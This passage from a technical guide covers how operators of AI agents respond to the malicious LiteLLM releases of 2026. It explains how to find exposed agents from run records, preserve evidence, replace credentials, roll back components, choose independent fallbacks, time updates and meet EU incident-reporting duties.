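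An operator searching for affected machines needs a wider time window than either figure. LiteLLM tells users to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00. The maintainers and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, but company mirrors and local caches could have supplied them for longer.

### Finding every agent that ran the package

With run records, the search takes a few lines of code. The program below reads records in the format described earlier and a file, `agents.json`, that lists the packages each agent's developer chose and the names (not the values) of the credentials the agent held.

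```python
import json, pathlib

bad = {"litellm 1.82.7", "litellm 1.82.8"}
agents = json.load(open("agents.json"))

for path in sorted(pathlib.Path("runs").glob("*.json")):
    run = json.load(path.open())
    found = bad & set(run["packages"])
    if found:
        name = run["stack"]["harness"].split()[0]
        chosen = "litellm" in agents[name]["packages"]
        print(run["started"], name, *found,
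              "direct" if chosen else "transitive",
              agents[name]["credentials"])
```

An imaginary operator's results, grouped by agent, might look like this. The last column shows the information that would have been available to the operator if it had only a lockfile hash for each run.

| Agent | Version | How it arrived | Runs with that version | Credentials held | Lockfile hash alone |
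|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-agent | 1.82.8 | Direct; developer updated the lockfile | 24 March 11:31 to 25 March 07:50 | Model key, mailbox, accounts database | A new hash, as after any update |
| support-agent | 1.82.7 | Transitive, through an agent framework | 24 March 12:05 to 24 March 18:40 | Model key, customer records | No hash, because the build had no lockfile |
| code-agent | 1.82.8 | Transitive, through a tool server fetched at startup | 24 March 11:02 to 24 March 11:09 | Source code, cloud account | The same hash as the day before |

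An operator who has only hashes could still get an answer for the invoice agent by recovering the lockfile that matches the new hash from the project's history. For the code agent, the hash would be falsely reassuring. The package reached FutureSearch the same way, through a plug-in's dependencies. The lookup finds it only if the package list is built from the installed files and includes the tool servers' own environments.

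The list of runs is only a starting point for listing the exposed credentials, because the theft may have begun at installation, before the agent's first run, and the malware searched the whole machine. An agent that never used LiteLLM could have its keys stolen if it shared a disk with one that did. The example record has no field for the machine, and adding one would save the operator from having to match the runs against deployment logs.

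Build jobs may install a package without running an agent. LiteLLM published two scripts, written by a user, that search the logs of GitHub and GitLab build jobs for the malicious versions. Their default search window ends at 12:44, about half an hour before the quarantine. They also look for the package name followed by a single hyphen or equals sign, so they miss `litellm==1.82.8`, the format the installer uv uses to list installed packages. FutureSearch attributed 8,901 of the downloads of 1.82.8 in its 46-minute window to uv.

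An inventory is also useful for ruling out a component. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python SDK. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and does not install the SDK.

### The second LiteLLM compromise and other recent attacks

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious release, LiteLLM 1.107.0, this time through LiteLLM's own release system. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives the steps. LiteLLM noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to obtain a GitHub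 token with the organisation owner's rights, and then took two engineers' tokens. Early in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release with one token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM had strengthened its system after March by signing its images and restricting publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes. These measures did not stop the attacker, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. However, the build records listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, which has a hyphen that the real `BerriAI/litellm` lacks. The signature would have passed a check, but a user could have rejected the release by comparing the recorded source with the expected repository.

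The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and the official Docker images contained it from 11:46 to 14:20. The October attack therefore exposed users whom the Docker image had protected in March. The affected images included the one tagged `latest`, and only the image digest shows whether a machine ran an affected image, according to Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis*.

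LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, it suspected a recently patched software flaw and tokens left in log files. It published the account of the master key two days later. Anyone who uses a victim's early statement to decide what to search for should check for a newer one after a few days.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole credentials without any known effect on agents' answers, as did the malicious releases of the Tensorlake SDK in October and Microsoft's agent-framework in November.

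### Saving evidence and replacing credentials

After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine and to preserve evidence if their security team was investigating. Rebuilding the machine first would destroy that evidence, but replacing the secrets late gives the thief more time to use them.

1. Cut the machine off from the network but leave it running, so that its memory survives.
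2. Copy the memory, disk and logs to a system that the machine's credentials can't reach. In October the attacker deleted LiteLLM's build logs from GitHub, which left investigators with less to work from.
3. At the same time, use a clean machine to revoke the exposed credentials. Start with those that can create other credentials or publish software.
4. Look for unfamiliar use of each credential since the earliest possible installation.
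5. Rebuild the machine from a clean image, and clear package caches and mirrors so that they can't reinstall the malicious version.

The usual repair tools can restart malware. The October malware ran whenever Python started, and pip is a Python program, so `pip uninstall` could have started it again. LiteLLM advised users to first delete the files and stop the malware's background process from the command shell. It also warned that a machine may still be infected even if none of the known files are found.

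Speed matters most in step 3. After the October release, the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, looking for accounts that could run AI models at the victim's expense. An operator who had copied disks first and not yet revoked any keys would have been too late.

Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some credentials from the March campaign were still valid nearly five months later. In August, ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reported the security company CloudSEK's estimate that the campaign had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove a break-in. Corgea (2026) adds that the data came from the wider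 campaign, and that many of the organisations may have lost their secrets through Trivy and never installed LiteLLM. The totals are a reason to repeat an exposure search, but they are a poor measure of the effect of the two LiteLLM releases.

### Remedies by layer

Most suspected faults involve no theft, and the operator can respond by changing or disabling one layer.

| Layer | Remedy | What it can break | How to check that it worked |
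|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and route | Send requests to another provider, or bypass the gateway | Conversations in progress; settings that only one provider accepts | Logs outside the agent show the new address, and anomalies fall on the same tasks |
| Model | Request a dated snapshot, or replace the model | Prompts and tool calls tuned to the old model | The returned model name and a behavioural test both match the intended model |
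| Serving stack | Move to a platform with different hardware or software | Prices, speed and usage limits | Replayed requests succeed, including at busy times |
| SDK or harness | Reinstall an earlier version and turn off automatic updates | Support for newer models; security fixes | The running program's version and file hashes match the old release |
| Package | Remove it, or lock a clean version | Other packages that need it | An inventory of installed files no longer includes it, and every process has restarted |
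| Skill or tool server | Disable it and revoke its credentials | Tasks that depend on it; the agent may try riskier tools instead | Its description is gone from outgoing requests, and its old credentials fail |
| System prompt | Restore the last good text | Useful instructions added since | The digest of the outgoing text matches the old one |

Changing providers can break an agent in ways that look like a new fault. LiteLLM (2026) describes conversations that failed when its gateway moved them between OpenAI accounts, because they contained encrypted reasoning that only the original account could use. New conversations worked normally. In another incident, requests from Claude Code failed on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's platforms because they included settings that only Anthropic's own service accepted. Operators should test a new route with both an ongoing conversation and a new one.

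Checks after a version change should also cover spending, because a new version can work correctly and still cost much more. For about a week in July 2026, two LiteLLM versions disrupted the reuse of cached prompts for Claude Code on one Amazon interface. Answers stayed correct, but the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Upgrading to LiteLLM 1.91.2 fixed the problem.

To roll back a package, the operator needs a source for the old version. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* notes that when PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March, it blocked every version, including the safe ones. An operator with a private copy of 1.82.6 and its checksum could still rebuild.

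### Acting before proof

Let *L* be the daily cost of leaving the fault in place, *C* the daily cost of rolling back the suspect component, and *p* the probability that this component is the cause. If the rollback would remove the fault completely, it saves *pL* a day on average and costs *C*, so it pays when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If leaving the fault in place costs 100,000 a day and rolling back costs 10,000 a day, the operator should roll back when the probability that the component caused the fault is above 0.1, even if the component is probably not the cause.

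A statistical test does not give the probability *p* that the component is the cause. A p-value of 0.005 does not make this 99.5% likely, because confounding may explain the difference or the operator may have tested hundreds of components. A rough judgement that also considers timing, the component's function and rival explanations is a better estimate of *p* than one taken directly from the p-value, which measures something else.

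Rolling back a whole update first often makes sense. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an update of 64 packages caused the anomalies, and no package is more suspect than another. Each package then has a less than 1% chance of being responsible, so by the rule no single package is worth rolling back at 10,000 a day. Restoring the old lockfile is clearly worthwhile if it costs the same. The operator can then search for the responsible package while the agents run on the old versions.

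Blaming the wrong component has a further cost, because people stop looking for the right one. If *W* is the average cost of that distraction, a mistaken rollback costs *W* on top of *C*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *W*)/(*L* + *W*)

With *W* at 20,000, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If a mistaken rollback stops the investigation for a day, *W* is 100,000 and the threshold is 0.55. The operator can keep *W* low by continuing the investigation and describing the rollback as provisional. Deciding beforehand how many normal runs will count as success, and restoring the component if the anomalies continue, also helps. Publicly accusing a vendor needs much stronger evidence, because a mistaken accusation harms the vendor and the operator can't easily undo it.

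The same arithmetic justifies acting on very weak evidence when credentials may have been stolen. If replacing a set of keys costs 5,000 and their misuse would cost 1,000,000, replacing them is worth the cost once the probability of misuse exceeds 0.005. An operator who finds a known credential stealer on a machine therefore doesn't need to see misuse before replacing the keys.

### Choosing a fallback that does not share the fault

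A fallback is useful only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Adding systems helps less than their number suggests if they share components. For *n* systems with the same correlation *r* between the failures of any two, the effective number of independent systems is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the correction used earlier for repeated runs by one user, and it follows from the variance of an average. Averaging the results of *n* systems divides the variance by *n* if they fail independently, but only by the effective number given above if their failures are correlated. Five systems at *r* = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and adding more of the same kind can never raise that count beyond 1/*r*, which here is 2. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 makes the original five count as about 3.6.

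The chance that both fail is easier to interpret when there is one main system and one backup. The two agents in the earlier example each failed on 1% of days and, because they shared a package, failed together on about 0.5% of days. If one were the other's backup, it would be down on about half the days when the operator needed it, compared with 1% of those days if their failures were independent.

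Operators seldom have enough joint failures to measure *r*, but they can use the run records to exclude any fallback that contains the suspect component, and then prefer the one that shares the fewest other parts with the current stack. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* gives examples of fallbacks that share too much. An Anthropic outage on 25 October 2026 affected Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, so switching between them on the same service would not have helped. Different companies' services can also fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in overlapping outages on 3 September.

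Operators can easily overlook the gateway as a shared point of failure because its purpose is to provide fallbacks. If LiteLLM is the suspect, switching between providers behind it does not help, because every request still passes through it. The October malware also tried to copy the provider keys stored in the gateway's database, and revoking those keys disables every fallback that uses them. A safer fallback is a small program that calls one provider directly, with its own lockfile and a key that the gateway never holds. It should handle a little real traffic now and then, because it could otherwise stop working without anyone noticing.

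### Waiting for new releases or patching at once

PyPI recommends a waiting period for new releases and uses three days as its example. In uv, the setting is `exclude-newer = "P3D"`, and pip has a similar option. A three-day wait would have kept out both LiteLLM attacks, the two releases of agent-framework, and the malicious versions of the telephony SDK Telnyx, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Attackers compromised Telnyx three days after LiteLLM. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security enforces a three-day wait for its customers and says the October attack harmed none of them, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

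The same gateway also illustrates why operators may need to update quickly. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys that could let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, which many operators had gone back to in March because it was free of malware. The security company Penligent reports that attempts to exploit the flaw began about 36 hours after the advisory spread. If a fix and its advisory come out on the same day, an operator who waits three days before installing updates is exposed for about a day and a half after the attacks begin.

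LiteLLM has announced that it will give organisations in its private registry the fixes for its most severe flaws before it publishes them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from a public patch. Everyone else will receive the fixes on publication, at the same time as attackers.

Caution about updates can also lead to a habit of running old software. FutureSearch (2026) describes a billing fault that persisted because the company had chosen an older LiteLLM version, even though a fix had been available for three weeks. Its engineers had grown wary of LiteLLM updates, partly because of the March attack.

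Operators can combine the two policies by making routine updates wait and letting security fixes through at once, which the update tools Dependabot and Renovate already do by default. They should skip the wait only for fixes to flaws listed in an advisory database, because an attacker can describe any release as urgent. When they do skip it, they should install the lowest version that contains the fix, since it has been public for longer than the newest one. For a gateway open to the internet, 36 hours is short enough to justify patching first and testing afterwards. Waiting is usually the smaller risk for a library that handles only trusted input.

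Waiting to install a new release relies on somebody else finding the malware. FutureSearch discovered the March attack because one of its machines installed the release and crashed. Security companies scan new packages without using them in production, so detection would continue even if everyone waited, but stealthier malware could go unnoticed until after the waiting period.

### Telling other users and the authorities

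A report sent only to the maintainers may reach the attacker. During the March attack, the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion. PyPI received 13 reports through its malware-report button, and its staff could block the package without the maintainers' help. A report should include the exact version, the file's checksum and the evidence, but not the operator's secrets.

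Findings about packages then spread through machine-readable advisories. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) lists the package and its first and last affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A scanner can compare that range with every inventory an operator holds. The advisory appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload, so scanning limits the damage but does not prevent the first thefts. The incident had no CVE number, so a tool that searched only for CVEs would have missed it. Advisories for container images should list the digests.

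Vulnerability databases list affected versions of packages, but no widely used database gives an affected range for a hosted model or endpoint that a scanner could match against run records. Providers report outages on status pages and sometimes publish an investigation weeks after a fault. An operator who finds a fault can still send the provider the endpoint, region, model name and dates, with test prompts and the outputs from before and after the change. Other customers can repeat those tests if the operator publishes them.

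Two European laws require some companies to report. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw. Manufacturers send these reports to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running on users' systems, as a compromised release could.

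The reporting duty falls on whoever places the product on the market, so a company that sells an agent may have to report. A company that only uses an agent usually does not, though data protection law may require it to report a theft of personal data. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt. A hosted model that isn't part of a manufacturer's product generally falls outside the Act.

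The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident means harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Neither duty covers an unannounced update that only makes an agent perform worse.
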